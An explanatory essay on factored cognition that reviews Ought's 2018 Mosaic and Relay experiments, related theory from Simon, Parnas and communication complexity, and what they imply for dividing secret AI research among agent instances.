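# How far research tasks can be divided among workers who see little: evidence from factored cognition experiments and agent systems

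## Factored cognition and the problem of dividing secret research

Factored cognition means trying to do a complex thinking task by dividing it into small subtasks that workers can do without knowing the whole. A worker may be a person or one running copy of an AI model. The non-profit Ought tested the idea with people from 2018 to 2020. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes the aim as solving difficult problems with "small and mostly context-free contributions" from individuals who lack the big picture. Ought hoped this would help people supervise AI. The same division might also help a laboratory keep a research method secret, if AI systems could do the research without any one of them holding much of the method.

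Ought's criterion is much stricter than the ordinary division of labour. A car company gives the battery to one team and the steering to another, but both teams know that the company is building a car. Under Ought's criterion, a subtask is self-contained only if someone can solve it without knowing the task it serves. If the task is a hard physics problem, a person who has never seen that problem, and may not even know that it concerns physics, should still be able to solve the subtask. Context means everything a worker receives about the wider task beyond its own instruction. A fully self-contained subtask needs no context, but Ought concedes with the word "mostly" that many subtasks will need some.

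### A small example

In *Capability amplification*, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who sat on Ought's board, imagines a question-answering system that fails on the question "Which is more water-soluble, table salt or table sugar?" (paulfchristiano, 2019). A person with access to the system asks it easier questions: how to quantify solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person compares the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble.

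A decomposition tree is a drawing of this, with the main question at the top and the easier ones beneath it. In a larger tree, the sub-questions have their own sub-questions, and so on. If a different worker handles each question, the worker who looks up salt never sees the question about sugar.

This is factored generation, in which the workers divide up the work of producing an answer. In factored evaluation, they divide up the work of judging an answer someone else produced. Suppose one expert answers "sugar" and another "salt", and a judge who knows no chemistry has to pick. The judge can ask each expert for the figures behind the answer and give each figure to another judge to check.

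Even in this example, the workers must use the same temperature, because sugar dissolves far better in hot water than in cold. If the sugar worker looks up a figure for boiling water and the salt worker looks up one for room temperature, the comparison will be wrong even though both figures are correct. The temperature is part of the subtasks' interface, meaning the decisions and formats that must match for their results to fit together. The person at the top can fix the problem by adding "at 20 degrees" to both instructions, which gives the workers a little context without telling the salt worker that sugar is involved. Showing both workers the full question and letting them sort out the temperature themselves would also work, but it would reveal the question to everyone.

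### Iterated amplification

The idea grew out of a problem in training AI models. Developers normally train a model by showing it good outputs or by scoring its outputs, but for some tasks, such as designing a transit system, nobody can do either well. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method for such tasks called iterated amplification. OpenAI announced it in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) as a way to specify complicated behaviour by demonstrating how to break a task into simpler ones.

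The method needs a person H and a model X that is still in training. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q and writes a sub-question that would help with it.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. H reads the answer and writes the next sub-question, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the sub-answers into an answer A.
4. X learns to predict A directly from Q.

At the start X answers at random, so H gets no useful help from it. X then learns to answer easy questions, H uses those answers to tackle slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. If all goes well, X eventually approximates what an enormous team of copies of H would have answered. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate H's part (choosing sub-questions and combining answers) and generates the training data.

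Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of H. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. This is a good result for the training method, but Christiano and colleagues write that their experiments don't show whether people can divide real work this way, though they argue that it is likely. To compare two transit designs, for example, H could ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, and split each of those questions further.

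Christiano and colleagues set a low bar for success, however. If ten copies of X together do 10% better than one copy, X can learn from the result, even if the collaboration was wasteful. The work is also divided only during training. Afterwards, X receives the whole question and answers it in whatever way it has learned. They regard this as important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem whole. A laboratory that divided research for secrecy, by contrast, would work less efficiently on every project and would have to keep the pieces apart for as long as the work lasted.

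### Ought's plan to test the idea with people

Iterated amplification depends on an assumption about thinking in general, which Ought set out to test. AI models of the time could not do open-ended reasoning, so Ought used people instead.

Ought motivates the project with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes at a computer you can answer many questions, but probably not one about supersymmetry if you have never studied the field. Now suppose that during those 15 minutes you can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes and 100 copies. Two levels of delegation give you 10,100 assistants, none of whom has thought about anything for more than 15 minutes. Whatever a physicist gets from years of study would have to be contained in the messages that the copies pass to one another. What, if anything, would such a group be unable to do?

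In July 2018 Ought had little evidence either way. Its *Progress update* (2018) for that month mentions only informal experiments in which a single user filled in a whole tree. Such a user remembers every branch while working on the next, so these experiments cannot show how much harder the work becomes when each person sees only one piece. Ought therefore planned sessions with about five people to gather evidence on this with little effort. By the end of the year it had run several such sessions, with mixed results. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) for December describes two ways to force people to work in small units, a time limit and a bandwidth limit, which caps the number of characters a worker may read or write.

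In March 2019 Ought moved from factored generation to factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Generating an answer to any interesting question took extremely large trees. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Where experts can already give good answers, it makes little sense to rebuild their abilities from small pieces. For training a model, a judgment that one answer is better than another serves as a reward, whereas a developer cannot learn from a demonstration alone how bad a near miss is.

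Throughout, Ought limited context to make the work easy to supervise and imitate. It wanted to train models on human deliberation, and the only concrete way it knew to get the data was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts. A recording of a worker who has read only 400 characters includes nearly everything specific to the task, whereas no recording can capture which memories led to an answer after a worker has spent a week with a book. In its December 2018 summary, Ought describes pieces that individuals can supervise without knowing the big picture, and in its January 2020 report on arguments about film reviews, it says the purpose of small pieces is to make each step easier to check and automate. The 2022 tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* still centres on direct supervision of reasoning steps.

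Ought was not trying to hide anything from its workers. During at least one of the 2018 sessions, participants discussed strategy in a chat while they worked. Ought also added "oracles", participants with full background information who answered the less interesting sub-questions directly. It later published the complete dataset of its film-review experiment.

### Why a laboratory would divide research among AI instances

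Secrecy becomes a concern when the workers are agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Agents now carry out a growing part of AI research. An agent that works on a secret method has to receive some of that method as text. Its transcript, the log of what it read, wrote and did, then contains that text and whatever the agent found out. A thief who copies one long transcript may get an organized account of the project, including failed attempts. An attacker who gains control of a single running instance could ask it about the project.

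The laboratory wants to protect the recipe, meaning the choices and findings that would let an outsider reproduce the result. Security writers treat this as a separate asset from the trained model. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an older essay, names two things that AI laboratories must guard, "algorithmic secrets" and the model weights (the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model). Unlike the weights, a recipe can be short enough for one person to remember.

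The standard defence is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* makes it the central principle for protecting this kind of knowledge. It lists 44 avenues of attack in nine categories and describes five levels of security for five levels of adversary. The lower levels mostly extend the need-to-know rules that companies already have, while the higher ones call for isolated systems and facilities and substantial restrictions on ordinary research practices. Those restrictions would make human researchers less useful, because much of their value comes from talking to one another.

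AI instances seem easier to compartmentalize than people, at least in theory. A new instance of a model can start with no memory of the project, and it does not communicate with other workers unless someone gives it a channel. An orchestrator (the agent or program that divides the task, hands out the pieces and combines the results) could give each instance one fragment and delete the instance afterwards, so that a stolen transcript from one instance would expose only that fragment. The orchestrator would still hold the plan, but the laboratory would have one component to guard closely instead of hundreds. Whether this is worth doing depends on how good the research is when every worker sees so little.

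### Context needed and disclosure

Two easily confused quantities affect how far secret research can be divided: the context a worker needs to do good work, and disclosure, which is how much of the recipe the worker sees or can infer from its piece. More context often means more disclosure, but the amount disclosed for a given amount of context varies enormously.

Disclosure can sometimes be reduced with almost no harm to the work. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which company is meant. Staff can discuss a model's behaviour without naming the company, and anyone who overhears them learns less. Similarly, the words "at 20 degrees" in the salt example repair the interface without revealing anything.

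At other times the worker needs the information that the laboratory wants to hide. Suppose the secret is a particular order in which to feed training data to a model. An agent writing a function that sorts records by a numerical score needs no context, and sorting is so common that the task reveals very little. Another agent has to explain why the latest training run did better than the one before. To do that well, it has to know how the data order changed between the runs, and it also learns that the change worked, which is part of the secret too.

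The number of characters a worker reads is a poor measure of how much of a secret they learn. The central trick of a secret method may fit in one sentence, well inside any bandwidth limit that Ought used, while a thousand pages of public software documentation reveal almost nothing about it. Theorists can prove how much information workers must exchange to solve some precisely stated problems, but those proofs also cover only the amount of information, not how sensitive it is.

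Supervision and secrecy also call for different kinds of subtask. A supervisor wants a subtask with a clear purpose, so that mistakes and bad intentions are easy to notice. A laboratory with a secret would prefer one that means nothing to a thief, but it may then mean little to the supervisor either. In his hardest case, from *Capability amplification*, Christiano asks how people who each work for a single day, and who have never encountered calculus, could together write a very good textbook on general relativity. None of them would understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across a great many people who could still write correct sentences about it. Christiano calls this a hard problem and sees it as an obstacle, whereas a laboratory that wanted no worker to understand its method would be creating the same problem deliberately.

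Ought's experiments therefore provide evidence about how well people perform divided work, but little about how much of the whole task the fragments disclose. Ought reported how many problems participants solved and how long they took, or how often judges with a partial view accepted true claims and rejected false ones. To measure disclosure, it would have had to ask each participant afterwards what the whole task was, or give an outsider a few fragments and see how much of the rest they could reconstruct. It had no reason to do so, since nothing in its experiments was secret.

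## What theory says about how much each worker must see

Long before Ought began, researchers were asking how much information the parts of a task must exchange. They found that some tasks split easily into nearly independent parts, while in others the parts must exchange nearly all their information.

### Near-decomposability

Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic account of systems that divide well. Its example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, thick walls between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the temperatures within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

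Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable, because the links within its parts are strong and the links between them are weak but not negligible. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run and is affected by the others only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. If a task has the same structure, a worker on one part can rely on a brief summary of each of the others.

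Simon concedes that vanishingly few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thinks that most things in the real world are only weakly connected with most other things. He also raises the possibility that we may see divisible systems everywhere because we fail to understand the other kind. If so, the problems people have already solved make research look more divisible than it is. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that non-linear causation, which Simon's 1962 paper leaves out, is a problem for near-decomposability. When a small cause can have a large effect, ignoring a weak link is unsafe. In AI training, for example, a slightly larger learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) can ruin an entire run.

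### Information hiding

How strongly the parts are linked also depends on where you divide the task. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) divides a small program in two ways. The program reads lines of text, produces every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

Parnas thinks most programmers would divide the program roughly by the steps of the process, with one module (a separately written part) to read the lines, one to shift them, one to alphabetize them and one to print them. His alternative is to list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and hide each one in its own module. A line-storage module, for instance, hides how the text is arranged in memory. Programmers working on the other modules can write code that gets the third character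 of the second word in line five without knowing how that character is stored.

Parnas lists five decisions that someone might later want to change. The table shows which modules depend on each.

| Decision | Division by steps | Division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keep all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Pack four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
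| Keep an index of the shifts instead of storing them in full | Shifter, alphabetizer, output | Shifter |
| Alphabetize everything before output begins | Alphabetizer, output | Alphabetizer |

Both divisions could produce the same program, so the context a worker needs depends partly on how the work is divided. A laboratory that divides a project by steps, into data preparation, training, evaluation and analysis, can expect the analyst to need details from every earlier step.

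Parnas wanted to make programs easier to change and understand. He had no secrets to protect, but people who do can learn from one of his mistakes. He specified that his shifter module would deliver the shifts in a particular order, which the other modules didn't need. He later called this a design error because the interface revealed more than necessary. Hiding information can also make a program much slower unless the programmer takes special measures, because the modules constantly call one another.

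### A project with 12 decisions

Suppose a project consists of 12 decisions, grouped into four modules of three, with one worker per module. If each module depends on one outside decision, each worker sees its own three and one more, or 4 of the 12. If each module depends on six outside decisions, each worker sees 9 of the 12, so dividing the project hides only three decisions from each worker.

Suppose two workers pool what they saw, or a thief copies both transcripts. In the first case, the pair has at least 6 decisions, if each worker's outside decision belongs to the other's module, and at most 8, if the two outside decisions are different and come from the remaining modules. Three workers together have at least 9 and may have all 12. In the second case, two workers can have all 12 if their views complement each other.

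Adding workers doesn't necessarily reduce how much each one must see. If the three decisions inside a module all depend on one another, three workers who split the module must each still see all three. Dividing a project into pieces smaller than its groups of interdependent decisions creates more transcripts without making any worker's view much smaller.

The count of decisions, like the number of characters a worker reads, is a poor guide to disclosure because it treats all decisions as equal, when a single one may be the whole secret. It also includes decisions that a worker could guess. For example, a worker who knows a model's size and training budget can estimate several other settings from published research. Measuring disclosure in bits would give such decisions less weight.

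### Tasks whose parts must exchange almost everything

Hiding a decision behind an interface works when the other workers need only a short summary of it. Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, has proofs that for some tasks no short summary is enough. In its basic model, two parties each hold an input the other can't see, and they want an answer that depends on both. Theorists count only the bits the two must exchange in the worst case, and put no limit on how much each party can compute.

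The best-known task is set disjointness. Suppose there are n possible experiments. Alice has a list of those that have failed, and Bob has a list of those planned for next month. They want to know whether any experiment is on both lists. Alice could send her list as n bits, one yes or no per experiment, and Bob could reply with the answer in one more bit. Chattopadhyay and Pitassi (2010) prove in *The Story of Set Disjointness* that no method that is always right can do better than n + 1 bits.

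Their proof is short:

1. Take the cases in which Bob's list contains exactly the experiments that are missing from Alice's. There are 2ⁿ of them, and the right answer is always "no overlap".
2. Suppose two of these cases produced the same exchange of messages. If you swapped Bob's lists between the two cases, the messages would stay the same, because each party reacts only to its own list and to the messages so far.
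3. After the swap, however, at least one of the two pairs of lists does overlap, so "no overlap" would be wrong.
4. Each of the 2ⁿ cases therefore needs its own exchange, and lists that overlap need at least one more. That is too many for n bits to tell apart.

Allowing random choices and a small risk of error reduces the number of bits needed, but that number remains proportional to n. *Information complexity of the AND function in the two-party, and multiparty settings* (Filmus, Hatami and colleagues, 2017) cites an exact figure from earlier work, which is about 0.48 bits per possible experiment for long lists as the permitted error shrinks to zero.

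Alice and Bob need to communicate less when their lists are short. *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Set Disjointness* (Håstad and Wigderson, 2007) shows that if each list has k entries, the number of bits they must exchange still grows in proportion to k, but doesn't depend on how many experiments are possible. Alice and Bob share a long series of random subsets of all the experiments. Alice names the first subset that contains her whole list, and Bob crosses off every entry on his list that lies outside it, since those entries can't be on hers. If the lists don't overlap, this removes about half of his entries. They then repeat the process, with whoever has the shorter list naming the subset.

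The messages also have to be informative. Filmus and colleagues distinguish the number of bits sent from the information cost, which is how much Alice learns about Bob's input plus how much Bob learns about Alice's. Checking two lists for overlap means checking whether each experiment is on both, and 0.48 is the information cost of one such check in the worst case. So for the hardest lists, Alice and Bob can't get the answer without learning a good deal about each other's experiments.

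These are worst-case results. If all the failed experiments used too high a learning rate, Alice can say so in a sentence. Other tasks need little communication whatever the inputs. For example, a short random fingerprint is enough to check whether two long files are identical. The lower bound rules out a general recipe for dividing any task among workers who exchange little, but it doesn't show that a typical research task needs as much communication as set disjointness.

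### Computing without seeing the inputs

Cryptographers have proved that several parties can compute any fully specified function of their private inputs while each party learns only the output and whatever follows from it. This is called secure multi-party computation.

For example, suppose three teams want to know how many of their training runs failed in total, without revealing their own counts. Each team splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other teams. The arithmetic wraps around at some large number, like the hours on a clock, so that a single piece reveals nothing. Each team then adds the three pieces it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to the total, but no team has seen another's count. Multiplication can work in a similar way with extra rounds of messages, and addition and multiplication together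 are enough for any computation of fixed length.

The guarantee depends on assumptions about the parties and the network. If an attacker controls fewer than a third of the parties, and messages arrive reliably from known senders, the honest parties can always get the correct output. With private channels between the parties, this holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. If half or more of the parties may cheat, as when two parties don't trust each other, the general methods rely on cryptographic assumptions, and a cheater may be able to take the output and leave before the others receive it. In every case, the output itself can reveal private information. For example, two people who securely compute their average salary can each work out what the other earns.

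Alice and Bob could use such a method to compare their lists. This doesn't contradict the lower bound on what they must learn, because that bound applies to parties with unlimited computing power, who could break any encryption. Real parties have limited computing power, so they can exchange many encrypted bits that neither can read.

### Research whose steps are not yet known

Secure computation needs a function written out in full before the parties start, and research rarely begins with one. Simon distinguishes a blueprint, which describes the desired result, from a recipe, which describes the process that produces it, and he describes much of science as finding the recipe for a given blueprint. A laboratory may be able to specify that it wants a model that learns from half as much data, and even write a program to test for this. But it can't give the parties a protocol for getting there,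 because the next experiment depends on how someone interprets the last one.

An AI model is itself a fully specified function, so several servers could in principle run a researcher model under secure computation, each holding only random-looking pieces of its transcript. This would protect the transcript from a thief who broke into one server, but it would not divide the research, because the model would still read the full context. It would also take an extremely large amount of computing, because a large model performs billions of multiplications for every word it writes and the servers would have to carry out each one jointly.

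Ought ran a small demonstration of what can be done when the steps are known. Its program Affable records what a person does to answer a question and reuses those actions for similar questions. Ought engineer Derek Elkins used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation using only functions. He answered questions about two small expressions. One applied a function that returns its input to another such function, and the other used a function that takes two inputs and returns the first. Affable could then evaluate every later expression without human help, including exponentiation and programs that run forever. Elkins confirmed this by reading the learned rules as code.

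Two examples were enough because the lambda calculus has very few kinds of expression, and a handful of rules covers them all. The demonstration shows that specified computation can in principle be divided into tiny steps that each need almost no context. It doesn't show how much work this takes, and even simple arithmetic becomes a long chain of steps when every number is a function. Nobody had to discover how to evaluate an expression, either, because Elkins was following the design of an existing abstract machine.

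### Errors and votes

Long chains of small steps are fragile. If each of 100 independent steps is right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the chain succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time.

Voting makes a chain of steps much more reliable. If three workers do each step separately and the majority answer wins, a step fails only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. The chain of 100 steps then succeeds 97% of the time. The table gives results for longer chains and more votes, treating any two wrong answers as if they agreed.

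| Steps | One worker per step | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 99% |

Voting among language models later made an error-free run of more than a million steps possible. But the arithmetic holds only if workers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. Suppose that in half of the 1% of cases where a worker goes wrong, the wording of the question misleads every copy in the same way. Then no number of votes can raise the success rate for 100 steps above 61%. Voting also requires answers that can be compared. Three workers who sort a list should return identical lists, but three explanations of a failed training run will differ, and somebody has to judge them. Voting also makes it harder for a laboratory to protect a secret, because three transcripts now contain each fragment instead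 of one.

A remedy that takes less work is to check each piece before using it. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by blind search would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. The clicks also make the job easy to divide, since ten people could each set one dial without knowing anything about the other nine. In software, a test that a single function passes or fails can often serve as the click. A new training method may have no such test for each component if its three components improve the model only when all of them are present.

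### The plan behind the pieces

Someone also has to decide how to divide the work. In both of Parnas's divisions, the designers must make every decision that affects more than one module before separate work can begin. When they divide by steps, the formats that connect the modules are so complex that the teams have to develop them together.

Dividing a task well takes knowledge of the whole task. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) models the choice of pieces as a search for subgoals that reduce the computation needed to plan all the journeys someone might take on a map. A bad subgoal can increase that computation. In one example, a stop at the midpoint saves effort for two systematic search methods but slows a random walker, which would often have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint. In an experiment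 with 806 people on 30 small maps, a preference for places that lie on many of the shortest routes best fit the participants' choices, and identifying those places requires the whole map.

The planner doesn't need to know every detail. In the 12-decision project, if each module depends on one outside decision, at most four decisions cross a boundary between modules, so the planner can settle those four and leave at least eight to the workers. If each module depends on six outside decisions, at least eight cross a boundary, and the planner has to deal with most of the project. Research requires the planner to see even more, because there is no complete plan at the start. The planner has to read results as they come in, drop the approaches that failed and write new subtasks based on what worked. An orchestrator that does this for months will accumulate much of the recipe, even if each worker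 sees only a fragment.

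## Ought's experiments in dividing a task among people

In the autumn of 2018, Ought tried two ways for a group to solve problems without anyone working on them for long. In the first, run on a web app called Mosaic, each person saw one question from a decomposition tree. In the second, called Relay, people took ten-minute turns at the same problem and left notes for whoever came next. Neither group solved many problems. Ought called both experiments exploratory because it was still learning how to run such studies and didn't expect them to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

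| | Mosaic | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| What each person received | One question from the tree | The whole problem, with all earlier notes and code |
| Usual limit | 90 seconds per question | 10 minutes per turn |
| Tasks | Mostly exam questions about a text | Mathematical programming puzzles |
| Participants | 7 to 10 per session | 103 in total |
| Total time | About 50 hours, including discussion | About 48 hours |
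| Solved | A few of those attempted | 4 of 40 |

### The Mosaic sessions

Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week, with people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In six of the sessions, the group answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

A participant opened a workspace containing a single question and any text the asker had included. They could answer the question or write sub-questions for other people to answer in their own workspaces. They could also include a pointer, a link to text that the recipient could open or pass on unread.

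Suppose the exam asks why a narrator distrusts her uncle. The person at the top might ask which paragraphs mention the uncle, and then whether the narrator doubts what he says in each one. This works if she states her doubts outright. But suppose the fourth paragraph praises the uncle, and only the first shows that the narrator is being sarcastic. A worker who sees only the fourth will report that she admires him. Whoever writes the sub-question would have to mention the sarcasm, which they can do only if they or another worker has already noticed it.

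Ought had planned for a person to assign the work, but this was harder than expected, so it added an automatic scheduler to Mosaic. The scheduler kept people out of each other's workspaces, spread the work evenly over the exam questions, and made sure sub-questions were finished before the questions that depended on them. It needed to track how the questions were connected, but not what the text meant. A laboratory could assign secret work in the same way without anyone reading it first. Deciding what to ask does require understanding the text, but Mosaic spread that job over everyone who wrote sub-questions, so no single planner had to read every result.

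Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, or 6 to 24 times as long. If Ought means elapsed time, with several people working at once, the total labour was even greater. At 90 seconds a visit, one to two hours of work is 40 to 80 visits to a workspace. A person working alone remembers what they read a minute ago, but each visitor has to read the question, work out what its author wants, and write an answer for someone who may not have seen the same text.

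Because the sessions ended after an hour, the groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of them with more time. That is plausible for exam questions, but the sessions didn't test it.

The participants also lacked shared conventions. For example, Mosaic could give each branch of the tree a time budget, and people disagreed about whether to use all of it or return what they couldn't use well. They collected proposed norms in a document but were not yet following them consistently by December. Ought had learned early that it wanted a mostly stable group, whose members could get better at dividing questions together.

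People in a stable group have more context than their workspaces provide. After several weeks of SAT questions, a regular participant who opened a workspace about somebody's uncle could guess that it came from an exam passage and would know what a useful answer looked like. This context helps with every passage without revealing anything about a particular one. A laboratory could write similar conventions into every AI worker's instructions without disclosing its recipe, unless the conventions were part of the secret.

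### Limiting characters instead of seconds

Ought found that the 90-second limit forced people to divide the work but also made them frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about bandwidth limits, such as letting each workspace take in and send out at most 400 characters. Under such a limit, a worker can think for much longer about a very small amount of text.

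Four hundred characters is about 70 words. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person who does nothing but read can get through 375 words in 90 seconds. The character limit therefore allows much less context than the time limit, even though it feels more relaxed. It also makes failures easier to interpret, because lack of context is the likelier explanation, whereas a worker who fails under a time limit may also have just run out of time. A character limit would also work for AI workers, which can read thousands of words in seconds and which a 90-second limit would hardly restrict.

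Limiting how much each worker sees makes the tree of subtasks bigger. A 700-word passage fills ten workspaces of 70 words each, and working out how its parts fit together takes more. If one worker is to compare all ten reports, each report has to fit into 40 characters, or about seven words. Otherwise another layer of workers has to summarize the reports first, and each summary may drop an important detail. "Praises the uncle" fits into seven words, but it loses the wording that might have made someone suspect sarcasm.

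Six of the seven sessions used time limits, so by December Ought had little evidence on whether people do better with 400 characters and no time limit.

### Oracles and Ought's verdict

Ought also responded to slow trees by adding its fully informed oracles. If everyone agrees that a group could easily work out when a story takes place, an oracle can supply the date so that the ordinary participants can spend their hour working out the sarcasm.

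An hour of work then provides more evidence about the difficult branches, but a correct final answer is weaker evidence that the task can be divided. It shows this only if the group could also have produced the oracle's answers. Someone also has to judge in advance which branches are easy, and an oracle who knows the whole story may accidentally supply a detail that the questioner needed but forgot to ask for.

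In a laboratory, the equivalent would be an AI instance that had read the whole recipe and answered questions from workers who hadn't. The workers could then ask for context when they needed it instead of receiving it all at the start. But the laboratory would have to guard this oracle as closely as it guards the orchestrator, and check its answers for leaked information.

After the seven sessions, Ought was hesitant to draw conclusions, but said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with a bit more practice and more time per question. It also thought that the experiments probably hadn't reached the central difficulty of the problem. An SAT passage is short enough for one person to keep in mind, so dividing it makes an easy task harder. The argument for factored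 cognition concerns tasks too large for one person, and the sessions can't show whether the overhead of dividing the work would be larger or smaller on those.

### Relay

Ben Goldhaber built and ran Relay for Ought from September to November 2018. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both a mathematical idea and a working program. One is to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

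The first player received the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player took over both, and so on until someone found the right answer, which the website can check automatically. Every player could see the whole problem and everything earlier players had left, so Relay limited context only through the time it took to read, as when one employee takes over a project from another.

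Together, 103 programmers worked for 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four. In its December update, Ought reported slightly fewer people (98) and hours (about 47), spread over 281 turns, with the same four solutions.

Some chains succeeded, and others came close. Players solved a problem called "Prize Strings" in three turns, each building quickly on the work before. After 13 attempts at "A Scoop of Blancmange", the players had an answer that was off by one hundred-millionth, which the website counts as wrong. Seven people made significant progress on "Empty Chairs" but didn't finish it.

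The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on "Pandigital Step Numbers". In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, as in 5456. It is pandigital if it contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players' program used a row of yes-or-no flags to record which digits had appeared in a number so far. One line wrongly set the flag for the first digit to "no". The mistake was still there when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the chain's failure.

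A small test, such as finding all three-digit step numbers that contain 0, 1 and 2, could have caught this. The only one is 210, but a program that leaves out the first digit would find none. If the person who wrote the faulty line had left this test behind, the next player could have run it without understanding the rest of the program. Without such a test, players had to understand both the problem and the code to find the bug, and ten minutes was too short for that.

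Long notes also caused trouble. One participant described opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, participants spent their whole turn reading the problem and the notes. If every player adds to the notes and nobody shortens them, each chain must eventually reach a point where nobody has time to contribute.

Players tried to prevent this. They crossed out notes or put labels in square brackets to show their successors what to skip, and on one problem they spent several turns tidying the document and writing down next steps. In at least one document, players proposed setting aside some turns only to organize the notes. Ought listed three strategies that seemed to help: simplifying the material for the next player, writing tests for parts of the problem, and keeping a list of tasks marking which were ready to do.

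The participant who had faced the ten-page document made the most progress when the notes contained a definite next step. For example, one problem needed a fast primality test, a function that checks whether a number is prime. The participant could write this in ten minutes without understanding the full problem. The subtask is self-contained, since the instruction fits in a sentence and anyone can check the result on known primes. It would also reveal only that the larger problem involves prime numbers.

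### Why Relay's results are hard to interpret

The players solved four of the 40 problems, but they had too little time for this to count as a decisive failure. The 281 turns averaged about seven per problem, or 70 minutes, which is within the range that Ought expected a single person to need. Fifteen problems received fewer than five turns, so even one person working without handovers could not have finished the harder ones among them in that time.

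The players also had little practice. They averaged about three turns each, and most took fewer, because a small number of players did much of the work. Ought noticed that people usually needed several attempts to get a feel for what the group needed, which was a small contribution that left the next player in a better position. Newcomers tended to try to solve as much as they could themselves.

Skill also varied widely, and some participants couldn't have solved these problems even alone with unlimited time. The players were mostly strangers, so they had no good reason to trust the code they inherited. Ought began running Relay with small teams to address some of these difficulties. But it never had comparable people solve the same problems alone, so it couldn't measure how much dividing the work reduced performance.

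Goldhaber later wrote that he couldn't conclude much about factored cognition in general, because the choice of problems, the mix of people or the software could each explain the poor results. He thought he had learned more about how to design software for this kind of work. Relay is useful for its examples of how handovers fail, but we can learn very little from its 10% success rate.

### The end of factored generation

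Ought gave up factored generation in March 2019, before it had tested any of these remedies thoroughly. Its trees had grown too large, and its workaround was to have oracles answer whole branches so that participants could study the ones where division was most likely to fail. Ought says this led to the change, because a good way to find those branches is to let an opponent choose them and win if the division fails there. The group is then mostly testing an answer instead of building one. The later judging experiments also ran into very large trees.

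The change ended the half of Ought's work that was more relevant to a laboratory wanting to divide its research. The judging experiments assume that an expert has already seen everything and produced an answer, but a laboratory with a secret needs workers who can produce answers without seeing everything. The 2018 evidence on whether workers can do this comes from about 100 hours of people's time, including time spent discussing strategy.

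In its 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought still described breaking long tasks into short, independently meaningful ones as the fundamental problem in building the kind of AI system it wanted. It suggested that the system could do the dividing itself, since deciding how to divide a task is just another subtask.

### What the failure means

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the outcome was obvious in advance to anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people. His essay is deliberately one-sided, and he warns that his considered opinions are usually kinder. A participant had told him that players spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth recalls turns of about five minutes, though he isn't sure; they lasted ten.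 His account may describe many of the chains, but it doesn't fit "Prize Strings" or the primality test.

He argues more broadly that good interfaces are scarce. Production lines show that people can divide work very finely once somebody has found a good way to split it, but finding a new split is difficult. Anyone who could do it reliably would make a great deal of money, so companies' continued struggle with it is evidence that nobody can. It is also hard to judge how well someone has done a piece of the work without knowing a lot about its context.

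Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who doesn't know the law writing a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the business needs. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a much better contract than the pair. He has seen the same thing at technology companies, where a product designer who can also program does far better than a designer working with a programmer.

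These examples show that division makes work worse, but not that it makes work impossible, since businesses run on contracts that owners and lawyers wrote together. A laboratory might accept somewhat worse research in exchange for secrecy, but it would need to know how much worse, and Wentworth's examples don't measure that. His owner and lawyer can also talk for as long as they like, which Ought's participants could not do within a workspace.

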